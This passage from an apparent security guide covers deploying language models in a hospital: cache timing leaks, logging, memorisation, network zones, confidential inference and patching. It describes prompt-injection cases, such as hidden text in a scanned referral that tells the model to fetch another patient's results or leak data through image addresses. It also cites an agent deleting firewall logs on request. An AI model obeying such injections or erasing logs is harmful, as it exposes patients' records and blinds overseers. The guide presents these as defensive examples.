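Sun and Xiao show that delaying fast responses to look like slow ones fails as a defence, because the server handles requests in a queue. When it skips work on one request, everything behind it finishes earlier. On one GPU, a match of 1,024 tokens moved all 16 waiting requests forward by 68 to 69 milliseconds. The attacker can therefore surround the guess with other requests and time those instead. Random delays hid the effect only when they averaged 9 to 16 times the time saved, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per response.

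The solution is to stop tenants from sharing cached text. vLLM accepts a secret "cache salt" with each request and mixes it into the label of the cached text, so only requests with the same salt can reuse that text. This feature is off by default, which leaves customers to do work that is the maker's responsibility under secure-by-design principles. Salts should be long and random, because anyone who guesses another tenant's salt can attack that tenant's cache as before.

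Sun and Xiao recommend that the layer with information about where the boundaries lie should set the salt. In the hospital, that layer is the records application, which could use a different salt for each patient. The model would then have to process the shared system prompt again for each new patient. At the speed they measured, reprocessing a system prompt of about 1,000 tokens would add less than a tenth of a second to a letter that takes several seconds to write, so the hospital has little reason to accept the leak.

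The hosted model raises a similar problem. Providers usually keep a separate cache for each customer account, but a gateway may send everyone's requests through one account. *KeyPooling* (2026) examined the identities that five gateways passed on to real models and found that shared credentials could undo the provider's separation. If two departments must not learn about each other's prompts, the hospital should give them separate provider accounts or ask whether the provider accepts a separate cache label for each department.

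Caches can also mix up patients' data without any attacker. vLLM lets an application give each image its own identifier so the server doesn't have to compute a hash. If two requests use the same identifier for different images, the server uses the first image for both. An application that labelled every scan "page-1" could put one patient's referral into another's discharge letter. Leaving the identifier out avoids this, because vLLM then identifies each image by its contents.

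### Logs

A gateway that logs complete prompts gradually builds a second copy of the patient records, usually with weaker access rules than the original. Help-desk staff, software vendors and anyone investigating a slow server may be able to read it.

NSA and its partners recommend logging a model's inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. This helps in investigating an attack but conflicts with keeping as few copies of patient data as possible. The hospital can resolve much of this conflict by keeping two logs. An operations log would record the time, the user, the model version, the number of tokens and any error code. A content log would hold the prompts and letters, with a short retention period and the same access rules as the patient records.

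The agencies also advise encrypting logs and keeping backups that nobody can alter, but such backups make it difficult to delete a patient's data on time. One solution is to encrypt each week's content log with a different key and destroy the key when the retention period ends, which makes every copy unreadable. The test gateway should handle only data about invented patients, so that its logs never need this protection.

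### Fine-tuned weights

Language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them word for word, particularly passages that appear many times. If the hospital trains its adapter on past letters, the adapter may contain pieces of patient records. The hospital cannot control access to each patient's data within the weights, because the weights do not store each patient's data separately. Anyone who can send prompts to the adapter may be able to extract parts of those records.

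The hospital can reduce this risk before training by removing names, dates and record numbers from the letters and deleting repeated text, although an unusual combination of illnesses can still identify someone. The hospital should limit use of the adapter to people allowed to read the original letters, and train a separate adapter for any group with different permissions. The adapter file needs the same protection as the records. NSA and its partners recommend storing weights in a highly restricted zone and requiring two people to approve access.

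How much a model memorises depends on the model, the data and the training settings, so the hospital should test its own model. It could invent 100 patients, each with a random eight-digit reference number, and include letters containing 50 of those numbers in a trial training run. Staff would then ask the trained model for all 100 numbers. If it gave five correct numbers for the patients in the letters and none for the others, it would have memorised 10% of the planted numbers. Staff should word their prompts in many different ways, because a model may reveal a number in response to one prompt but not another. The hospital would then discard the trial adapter and train the real one without the invented letters.

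### Why access checks belong outside the model

A system prompt instruction such as "only discuss the current patient" cannot reliably keep a hospital's patient data apart. The model would usually follow it, but the model processes the system prompt, the notes and any scanned letters as one stream of text, so a prompt injection in a scan could override the instruction. A model used to check whether a user has permission has the same weakness, because the text it checks may contain instructions aimed at it.

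A referral letter could contain hidden text telling the model to look up another patient and include their results. The attack may succeed if the model can search the records through an account that can read everything. To prevent this, the records application should run each search with the doctor's own permissions and only for the current patient, so that the search fails even if the model follows the hidden instruction. When the application builds a prompt, it should also leave out anything the doctor could not read directly.

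In security, a "confused deputy" is a trusted program that misuses its powers on someone else's behalf. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) illustrates the problem with an AI agent that approves purchases. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

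The guide also describes a support system that checks permissions once, when it starts, and keeps relying on that result after an attacker has taken over one of its components. It recommends that a central service outside the agent check every request. In the hospital, that service would check permissions each time a doctor asks for a letter, because the patient may have moved to another ward since the last check.

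These checks limit what an injection can reach, but they don't stop it from affecting the current patient's letter, so the doctor still has to review every draft. The application should also display drafts as plain text. If it loaded images linked in a draft, an injection could put patient data into an image's web address, and the doctor's browser would send that data to the attacker.

### Limiting where components can connect

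Stolen data is much less useful to an attacker who can't get it out of the hospital's network. The hospital's firewalls should block all outgoing connections except those on a short list.

The inference server needs no internet connection, since staff copy approved models to it from inside the hospital. But vLLM can fetch an image from a web address in a request, which could let an attacker reach the hospital's internal systems through the server. Administrators can restrict vLLM to approved sites and stop it from following redirects. An optional tool lets the model run Python code in a container, but that container has no network isolation by default. The letters system doesn't need the tool, so the hospital should leave it off.

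Incoming connections need limits too. Administrators can set an access key for vLLM, but the key protects only some of the server's functions. Anyone who can reach the server can still run the model without the key, through an address called /invocations. Depending on the set-up, they may also be able to pause the server or replace the model's weights. The vLLM project advises putting another program, called a reverse proxy, in front of vLLM to block every function except those the users need.

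Attackers can still steal data through an approved destination. If the office gateway is allowed to contact a hosted model's provider, malware on the gateway could use the same address to send files to the attacker's own account with that provider. The firewall would allow the connection because it goes to an approved company. A separate proxy that replaces any API key in an outgoing request with the hospital's own would make this much harder.

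### Short-lived keys with narrow powers

In the earlier inventory, one live gateway held both the patient-records key and the office key. An attacker who took it over could have read patients' prompts and sent them to the hosted model, and a single routing mistake could also have sent them there. The hospital should run two gateways. The clinical gateway would hold a key for the discharge-letter model and have no route to the internet. The office gateway would hold the hosted model's key and have no route to patient records.

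Each key should allow only what its holder needs. The clinical key could work for one model and only from the clinical gateway's address. The office key could have a monthly spending limit and be unable to create other keys. The joint guide recommends replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when a job finishes. A gateway runs continuously, so its keys could expire every hour. Malware on the gateway could still steal each new key, but the stolen keys would stop working within an hour of staff disconnecting the machine.

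*Tracekit Box* never gives AI agents the real key. The agent runs in a small virtual machine that contains only a placeholder. A proxy outside the machine replaces the placeholder with the real key when the request goes to an approved address, and removes the key from any response. A prompt injection therefore can't make the agent reveal the key, although it can still make the agent misuse the approved service. Gateways similarly keep real keys away from ordinary applications, so the keys that gateways hold need the tightest limits.

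### What the joint guide advises for agents

Suppose the hospital wants an agent to book the follow-up appointments mentioned in discharge letters. Giving it patient records would go against the advice of the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors to keep agents away from sensitive tasks. If the hospital went ahead, several of their other recommendations would limit the damage:

- The agent would have its own identity, so that staff could tell its actions from a doctor's and cancel its access separately.
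- It would run in its own zone and receive permission to book for one patient, which would expire after the booking.
- It could not change its own permissions or write to the logs.
- A person would approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, including sending data out of the network.
- The system's designers would decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made that decision could skip the check.

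The guide illustrates the rule about logs with an agent that installs security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because it has permission to. The deletion would fail if the hospital kept its logs in a zone where the agent could not change them.

The guide gives no measurements of how well these controls work. Human approval is probably the least reliable of them, because a doctor who must approve 40 routine bookings in a shift will soon stop reading them. The hospital should require approval only for unusual cases, such as cancelling an existing appointment, and begin with a small trial. The guide also recommends expanding an agent's powers gradually.

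### The hospital's zones

The hospital can now divide its network into zones. The table lists every connection each zone may open, and the firewalls block the rest. Replies can return along an open connection.

| Zone | What it contains | Connections it may open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff computers | Browsers on the wards and in offices | Records application, office gateway |
| Records | Records application, patient database, retrieval indexes | Document reader, clinical gateway, logs |
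| Document reader | A fresh small virtual machine for each scanned file | None |
| Clinical gateway | Key for the discharge-letter model | Inference server, logs |
| Inference | Inference server, whole GPU, approved weights | Logs |
| Office gateway | Key for the hosted model | Provider's address, logs |
| Testing | Package mirror, new models, test gateway, invented patients | Approved download sites |
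| Logs | Operations log and restricted content log | None |
| Administration | Build system, key service, inventory script | Every zone |

The administration zone is the most dangerous because it can reach everything. Administrators should enter it only from computers they use for nothing else, and NSA and its partners recommend requiring a second proof of identity besides a password. Staff move approved packages and models out of the testing zone through the administration zone, so a machine that downloads files from the internet never connects directly to one that holds patient data.

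This design takes more work than a single network. Someone has to maintain nine sets of rules, and a missing rule can stop letters on a busy ward. A smaller hospital could start with the two separate gateways and an inference server that has no internet access, which would prevent some of the worst leaks.

### Testing that each boundary holds

A firewall rule can look correct and still fail because of a typing error or an older rule that overrides it. Staff should therefore test each boundary by trying to cross it, using invented patient records.

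| Boundary | Test | Result if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Inference to internet | From the inference server, contact a website that the hospital controls | The connection fails and staff get an alert |
| Clinical to hosted model | Ask the clinical gateway for the hosted model by name | The gateway refuses |
| Staff to inference server | From a ward computer, call /invocations directly | The connection fails |
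| Patient to patient | Hide an instruction in a scan to fetch a second invented patient's results | The second patient's data never enters the prompt |
| Prompt cache | Send a long text with one salt, then the same text with another | The second response is no faster than for new text |
| Zone to logs | From a gateway, try to change an old log entry | The log system refuses |
| Expired key | Use yesterday's gateway key | The model server refuses |

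For the patient test, staff should examine the prompt as well as the draft. The model may leave the second patient's results out of one draft and include them in the next, so their absence from a draft doesn't prove that the application kept them out of the prompt.

Each test also needs a version that should succeed. If a tester can't reach the outside website from the inference server, they should try to reach it from a machine that has permission. Otherwise a website that was down would look like a working firewall. For the cache test, repeating the text with the same salt should produce a faster response. Staff can automate most of these tests and run them every night and after any change to the network.

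They can't test for an unknown flaw in a kernel or hypervisor in this way, but they can simulate the effects of one by giving a security tester full control of the inference server and checking what the tester can read, change or contact from there. The tester should be able to read the invented patients' prompts and send entries to the log. Anything else the tester can reach shows where a barrier is missing.

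## Protecting data from the operator of the machine

Firewalls and virtual machines keep the hospital's tenants apart, but they don't stop whoever runs a machine from reading the data on it. On the hospital's own servers, that person is one of its system administrators. On a rented server, it could be a cloud company employee or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account.

Encryption at rest protects a patient's notes on a disk, and encryption in transit protects them on the network, but the server has to decrypt them before a model can use them to draft a letter. The notes then stay in memory in readable form until the letter is finished, and anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor can copy them.

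Cryptographers have ways to compute on data without revealing it. Fully homomorphic encryption works directly on encrypted data, and multi-party computation splits a job among several companies so that none of them sees the whole. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a Google system by the security company NCC Group, rules out both for now. These methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

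The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading its contents. On current servers this is usually a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never receives. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its SEV-SNP. Running a model inside such an environment is called confidential inference.

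### Checking a machine before sending it data

Suppose the hospital wants to rent a server as a backup for the discharge-letter system. Encrypted memory won't protect its notes if the cloud company has loaded software that copies every prompt, so the hospital needs to know what is running before it sends any. It finds out through remote attestation, which means remotely checking hardware-signed evidence of what code is running in a trusted execution environment.

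Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes the process for a system that summarises private messages. The hospital's version would work in much the same way:

1. The hospital builds a virtual machine image from packages it has approved and works out the image's measurement, a hash of the code that the machine should start with. This is the expected value.
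2. The cloud company starts the image. Before any of the code runs, the processor's security chip computes the measurement for itself.
3. The code that starts first holds a hash of the next layer and checks it before loading it. That layer checks the inference server and the model, so one measurement at the bottom vouches for everything above it.
4. The records application connects and sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
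5. The virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys. The security chip then signs a report containing the measurement, the versions of the processor's firmware, and a hash that covers the public key and the nonce.
6. The application checks the report. If everything matches, it encrypts the patient's notes so that only the holder of the private key can read them, and sends them.

A company can use the same check to protect stored files. The hospital could encrypt its letters adapter, leave it on the cloud company's disks, and have a key service release the decryption key only to a machine with a valid report.

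Each part of the report prevents a different trick.

| What the application checks | What the operator could do without the check |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the chip maker | Write a false report |
| The measurement equals the expected value | Run altered software that copies prompts |
| The report covers the connection's public key | Pass on a real report from one machine and answer from another |
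| The report covers the nonce | Reuse an old report |
| The firmware is recent enough | Run firmware with a known flaw |

These checks are easy to get wrong. The security company Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe. According to the company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), reports did not include a nonce, so someone who broke into one machine once could have impersonated it indefinitely. The system accepted the patch level given by the firmware instead of checking it against AMD's certificate. The machine also read a settings file after the processor had taken the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used that file to load malicious code, and the report would still have looked valid.

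Meta fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four before launch, leaving eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar mistakes, and a hospital with a small IT team would probably make more, so it should use an existing tool for the checks. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes free software from Google that checks the server and then encrypts prompts all the way from the application to the protected machine. Customers of one Google service can also have Intel verify the report, so they don't have to rely on Google to vouch for itself.

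### How the processor and the GPU are joined

A confidential virtual machine protects data in the processor's memory, but a language model runs on a GPU, which has its own memory. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs therefore have their own confidential mode, and the processor and GPU have to establish trust before any data moves between them.

The GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it measures that firmware at startup. Nvidia's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, requests a signed report from the GPU. In Meta's system, the virtual machine compares the report with reference values from Nvidia and shuts down if they differ. If they match, the driver and the GPU agree on a secret key and use it to encrypt everything that passes between them. The GPU also locks its debugging connections and performance counters, which could otherwise leak information to the host.

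The protection has gaps on older GPUs. Meta notes that the H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, does not encrypt its memory. To read that memory, an attacker would have to tap very fast connections inside the chip's package, which is difficult but not impossible. Hopper GPUs also send unencrypted data to one another over NVLink. The newer Blackwell generation can encrypt that link, so a hospital whose model needs several GPUs should prefer Blackwell.

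### How much speed confidential inference costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with protection on and off on an Intel server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Their company, Confidential.ai, presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but the paper reports unfavorable results too. SGLang, in the table, is an open-source inference server similar to vLLM.

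| Model | GPUs | Set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 1 | Standard SGLang, 16 / 32 / 64 requests at once | 34.4% / 34.6% / 38.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 1 | Standard SGLang, 16 / 32 / 64 requests at once | 2.8% / 2.4% / 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1 | Patched SGLang, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 4 | Patched SGLang, long answers | 1.5% |
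| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 | Patched SGLang, long answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 8 | Patched SGLang, short answers | 14.4% |

The smallest model lost the most, mainly because confidential mode leaves the GPU idle between tokens. SGLang normally fetches each new token from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the transfer has to finish first. The Nemotron model's design prevents this overlap even without protection, so it lost little. A software patch restores the overlap, but as of June 2026 the patch was not yet a standard part of the common inference servers.

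vLLM had a related problem. Every instruction the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. With a 9-billion-parameter model, vLLM sent about 185 instructions for each step of writing, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28, on top of the 4.51 milliseconds that a step takes without protection. The delay is the same however many letters the GPU is writing at once, so it matters less on a busy server.

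Using several GPUs adds a second slowdown, because the GPUs must encrypt the intermediate results they exchange. In these tests, most of that traffic occurred while the model was reading the prompt. The slowdown was therefore much greater for answers of 256 tokens than for answers of 2,048, which spread the delay over more text. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the slowdown and still gave 94% of the speed.

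Results on older GPUs mostly fit this pattern. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4–8% on an H100, which shrank as batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200. Loading a model also takes longer, because all its weights must cross the encrypted connection. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which protection slowed switching between models. That would affect a server that keeps swapping models but not one that loads the letters model once.

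### The extra servers the hospital would need

The hospital's model has 8 billion parameters, so the vLLM test with a 9-billion-parameter model is a fair guide to its speed. A B200 writing eight texts at once produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it. At 600 tokens per discharge letter, that is 177 letters a minute without protection and 118 with it. Each letter would take about 4.1 seconds to write instead of 2.7. These figures leave out the time needed to read the notes, but a hospital that discharged 300 patients in a day and drafted all their letters within two hours would need only two or three letters a minute.

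The hospital would therefore need no extra servers, even with unpatched software. A larger organisation that keeps its GPUs fully busy can estimate how many it would need by dividing its current number by the share of speed that remains. If it has 20 GPUs, a 3% loss of speed raises the number needed to 21 (20 ÷ 0.97 = 20.6), and a 35% loss raises it to 31 (20 ÷ 0.65 = 30.8). It should check that its inference server includes the patch before buying more hardware.

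### What outsiders can verify about Apple's, Meta's and Google's systems

Three large companies run confidential inference for consumers. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone, and at first ran it only on servers with Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple announced that some requests would run in Google's data centres on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Meta's Private Processing uses AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, and Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD processors with Google's own AI chips.

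All three companies promise that their own staff cannot read users' data. They differ in how much of that promise an outsider can check.

| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that handles requests | Publishes all of it in compiled form | Gives compiled programs to eligible researchers | Publishes hashes of the programs |
| Who checks the servers' attestation | The user's device | The user's device | Google's own systems |
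| Access for researchers | Live servers in a research mode | Can run the programs in a setting close to the real one | Inspection of attestation evidence planned |

The Apple column comes from Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which in June described some of these protections as still to be phased in over the summer on the servers at Google. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For the most sensitive components, it requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so a single dishonest or hacked supplier could not fake a report. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that the software running beneath the virtual machines is open source.

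Meta records the hash of each program in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, and WhatsApp connects only to servers whose software is in the log. Meta could still publish a malicious program, but doing so would leave evidence for researchers to find. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private, so outsiders can see from the log when a model changes but not how it behaves.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the design that gives outsiders the least assurance. A user's device checks that the server can use a particular key, but Google's internal systems decide which servers may use it. Anderson and colleagues spent 100 working days reviewing the design and concluded that it protects well against a rogue employee. They wrote that user data would stay protected "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. They consider that power unavoidable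 because Google designs the AI chips. Apple's use of several manufacturers shows that a company can at least distribute that power.

Hardly any users will inspect these programs themselves, but users still benefit because a company that secretly changed its software would risk being caught. That risk is much greater when researchers can get the programs rather than only their hashes.

None of these services would draft the hospital's letters, but cloud companies now rent out the same kind of machine. If the hospital rented one, it would be in a stronger position than an iPhone or WhatsApp user, because it would build the software image and choose the model itself.

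### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the newest protected environments from Intel and AMD. The attacker puts a small device between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard and records the encrypted data passing through. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to CyberInsider. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

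The attack exploits a shortcut in how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data written to the same place in memory produces the same encrypted result as long as the key stays the same. Someone who watches for long enough can match encrypted values to their contents. The researchers recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign attestation reports, so they could produce valid reports for machines with no protection. They told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on the confidential virtual machine.

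Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD gives the same reason for offering no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). A real fix would require redesigning the processor's encryption hardware. Intel once sold a consumer version that varied the encryption with every write, but discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

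When a maker calls an attack "out of scope", it means the maker has not promised to protect against it. The attack may still be harmful and fixable. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records that other researchers found a physical way to run their own code on AMD's security chip, and that the company released updates even though it called the attack out of scope.

TEE.fail requires physical access to a server, and a technician who tried it in a data centre would have to get past guards and cameras. But an attacker could instead buy a server of the same type as the hospital's rented one, extract its signing key at home and use it to impersonate a protected machine. This would work against an application that accepts a report from any genuine chip, provided the attacker could also redirect the application's connection. The hospital should therefore accept reports only from specific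 chips that the cloud company has confirmed are in its data centres. Apple's record of machines serves this purpose, and Meta publishes a list of authorised machines.

Other attacks need no physical access. Fabricked (2026) exploits the motherboard firmware, which the cloud company controls. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious operator could use it to read a confidential virtual machine's memory on AMD processors and forge its reports. This damages AMD's claims more than TEE.fail does, because AMD's design is supposed to work even if that firmware is malicious. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. Those keys depend on the firmware version, so anyone with the secret could make a machine running old, flawed firmware look fully patched. The hospital should not rent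 machines with Milan processors.

The host can also learn something without breaking the encryption, by watching which parts of memory a program uses and when. According to AMD's *TDXRay*, AMD treats this as a known limitation and leaves software developers to deal with it. This is one reason Apple also vets the software outside the virtual machine.

### Leaks from inside the protected area

Attestation shows that the expected program is running, but that program may still have flaws. If the hospital had built its image with one of the malicious LiteLLM releases, the measurement would have matched the expected value, because the hospital would have computed that value from the infected image. The malware could then have read every prompt from inside the protected area. A backdoor in the model's weights would also work there.

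The model can also reveal data in its answers. If someone extracts old letters that an adapter has memorised, or a prompt injection gets another patient's results into a draft, the hardware will encrypt the leaked text like any other output but will not block it.

Some features deliberately send data out of the protected area. When a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, the model may write a web search, which goes as plain text through Meta's servers to a search company. Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each request to five searches, and lets users switch the feature off, but 100 characters is enough for a name and a diagnosis. The hospital's letters system doesn't need web search and should not have it. Its logs also need checking, because any full prompts they contain become readable again once they are written to an ordinary disk.

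The hardware also cannot keep the service running. The operator can switch the machine off at any time, so a backup that drafts urgent letters needs a fallback, even if that means a doctor types them.

### Own servers, a protected rental or a contract

To limit who can read its patients' notes, the hospital can run the model on its own servers, rent a protected machine, or send the notes to an ordinary hosted model whose provider promises in a contract not to keep them.

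| | Own servers | Protected rental | No-retention contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read notes during processing | Hospital administrators | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection | The provider's staff or an intruder there |
| What the hospital can check | Everything it runs | The software, through attestation | Very little beyond audit reports |
| Who patches the inference server | Hospital | Hospital | Provider |
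| Main weakness | Depends on the hospital's own security | Physical attacks and mistakes in the checks | Depends on the provider keeping its word |

A promise not to retain data covers what happens after the answer is finished, so it doesn't hide the notes while the model processes them. The hospital also can't confirm that the provider has deleted them, and even an honest provider may keep copies by accident, for example in an error log. But a contract, unlike hardware, can require the provider to report a breach, pay for the damage and submit to audits.

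A customer who rents a protected machine also needs a contract with the cloud company. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their protections cover, so the customer has to rely on the company to control who enters the building and opens the machines. The technology greatly reduces the number of people the hospital has to trust, but the hospital still depends on the cloud company and on the makers of the processor and the GPU.

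For the discharge letters, the hospital's own servers remain the best choice if the hospital can maintain them. It could also turn on confidential mode there if the hardware supports it. That would help against an intruder who took over the hypervisor, but much less against administrators who build the software image and can open the machine. The separate gateways and firewall rules should come first because they protect against more common failures.

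A protected rental is a sensible backup, and it may suit a smaller hospital that has nowhere safe to keep a server. It is better for patient notes than an ordinary rented machine and only slightly slower. The no-retention contract is enough for office work that contains no patient data.

Attestation also requires maintenance, because every update to the image changes its measurement. Staff have to publish the new expected value before the updated server can receive notes, and withdraw the old one afterwards. If they leave the old value in place, the records application will keep accepting a server with the flaw that the update was meant to fix.

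## Patching the software around the model

Everything in the hospital's deployment except the model is ordinary software, and patching it means installing the new versions that its makers regularly publish to fix security flaws. Staff will usually have more patches than they can test, and a new release may itself contain malware, as happened twice with LiteLLM in 2026. Much of the work is therefore deciding which patches to install immediately and how long to delay the rest.

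### From a published flaw to a confirmed fix

In April 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in how its gateway checked access keys. The gateway looks up each caller's key in a database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 put the key directly into the text of the database query, so an attacker could send database commands in place of a key. According to SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, the database ran those commands before the gateway decided whether to admit the caller. Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore read the AI provider keys stored in its database.

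A hospital running one of those versions would have had to go through six steps:

1. Learn of the flaw. LiteLLM posted its advisory on Monday 20 April, when a fixed version was already out. GitHub's central advisory database listed it only on Friday afternoon, and the first attacks came 36 hours later, early on Sunday.
2. Match the flaw to the inventory. Public databases describe each flaw in a form that software can read, as in OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), so a script can compare the affected versions with those the hospital runs.
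3. Judge how urgent the fix is.
4. Test the fixed version on the test gateway with invented patients.
5. Deploy it to the live gateways, keeping the old image in case the new one fails.
6. Confirm that the live gateways are running the new version. A program that nobody has restarted keeps using the old code, even if the new files are on the disk.

A hospital that relied on the central database and did not check it on weekends would have read about the flaw after the attacks began, whereas subscribing to LiteLLM's own advisories would have given it most of a working week's warning. Subscribing is free, so the hospital should subscribe to advisories for its gateway, its inference server and the other programs that handle patient data.

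A script that compares version numbers as plain text would place 1.83.10, the version LiteLLM recommended, before 1.83.7 and wrongly report it as flawed. Database entries also change. OSV last modified the entry for this flaw on 12 May, so the script should compare the whole inventory with the whole database every night instead of checking each flaw once.

A patch does not remove an intruder who got in before staff installed it. LiteLLM therefore published a way to search the database's history for signs of the attack. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers directly targeted three tables containing keys and settings, though nobody saw them use what they took.

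### Which layers need patches

The layers differ in what a flaw exposes and in what has to stop while staff install the fix.

| Layer | What a flaw may give an attacker | What stops during the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Access keys and logged prompts | The gateway, for a few seconds |
| Inference server | Prompts, and a way into the internal network | The model, while the server reloads the weights |
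| Orchestration (software that starts containers or links models to tools) | Control of whatever it starts, and the keys it stores | New jobs, and sometimes running ones |
| Container runtime and kernel | The whole machine | Every container, or the whole machine |
| GPU driver | Data from any program using the GPU | Every program using the GPU |
| Firmware | Control beneath the operating system | The whole machine |

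The Nvidia toolkit flaw and Copy Fail, which let programs escape from containers or take over a machine, belong in the fourth row. A flaw in LMDeploy, an open-source inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is an example from the second row.

Like vLLM, LMDeploy can fetch an image from a web address in a request. Before version 0.12.3, it accepted any address, including internal ones that outsiders could not reach. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) records the first attack on a decoy server 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's central database. Over eight minutes, the attacker asked for the server's cloud credentials, probed for databases on the same machine and tried a command that disconnects parts of an LMDeploy cluster from each other.

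Nobody had published exploit code for the flaw, but the advisory named the file and the missing check. Sysdig argues that these details are now enough for a language model to write a working attack. The project had posted the advisory on its own page three days before GitHub listed it centrally, so its direct subscribers again had a head start.

Attackers have also exploited flaws in the orchestration layer. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, counts 28 flaws in AI products among those that became known as exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers used two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, to break in and steal credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude. They then installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to reach other machines.

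Among all the flaws Garrity counted, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so attacks within hours are not typical of software in general. Sysdig sells tools for detecting attacks, which gives it good reason to write about the fastest ones. But an attempt on a decoy shows that someone is already searching for real servers, and many AI gateways hold keys worth stealing. The hospital should plan for attacks within hours on its gateways and inference servers, and can allow more time to patch other software.

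### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

Each flaw in the public catalogue of software flaws has a CVE number. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new numbers in 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, already twice its total of 48,150 for 2025. Both counts exceed a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the whole of 2026, which was already 46% above the original forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

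VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI, but changes in reporting also affect the totals. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the Linux project began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of bug fixes in 2024, so a higher count does not always mean that software has become less safe.

Large suppliers now deliver fixes in similar quantities. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to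 their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Five days later attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

Attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws that researchers find. Garrity counted 495 flaws that were first reported as exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. The final share of 2026's flaws that attackers exploit could differ, because some of the 495 were published earlier and attackers may take months to exploit a new flaw. Cornelißen reports that the ratio was still about 1.4% in November.

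Specialists disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Rescorla (2026) judges in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. Garrity expects defenders to gain more, because AI lets them find and fix flaws first. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted searches, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the share for all flaws. This is fair evidence that flaws found by AI are no more dangerous than others, but it doesn't show how much faster AI makes attackers.

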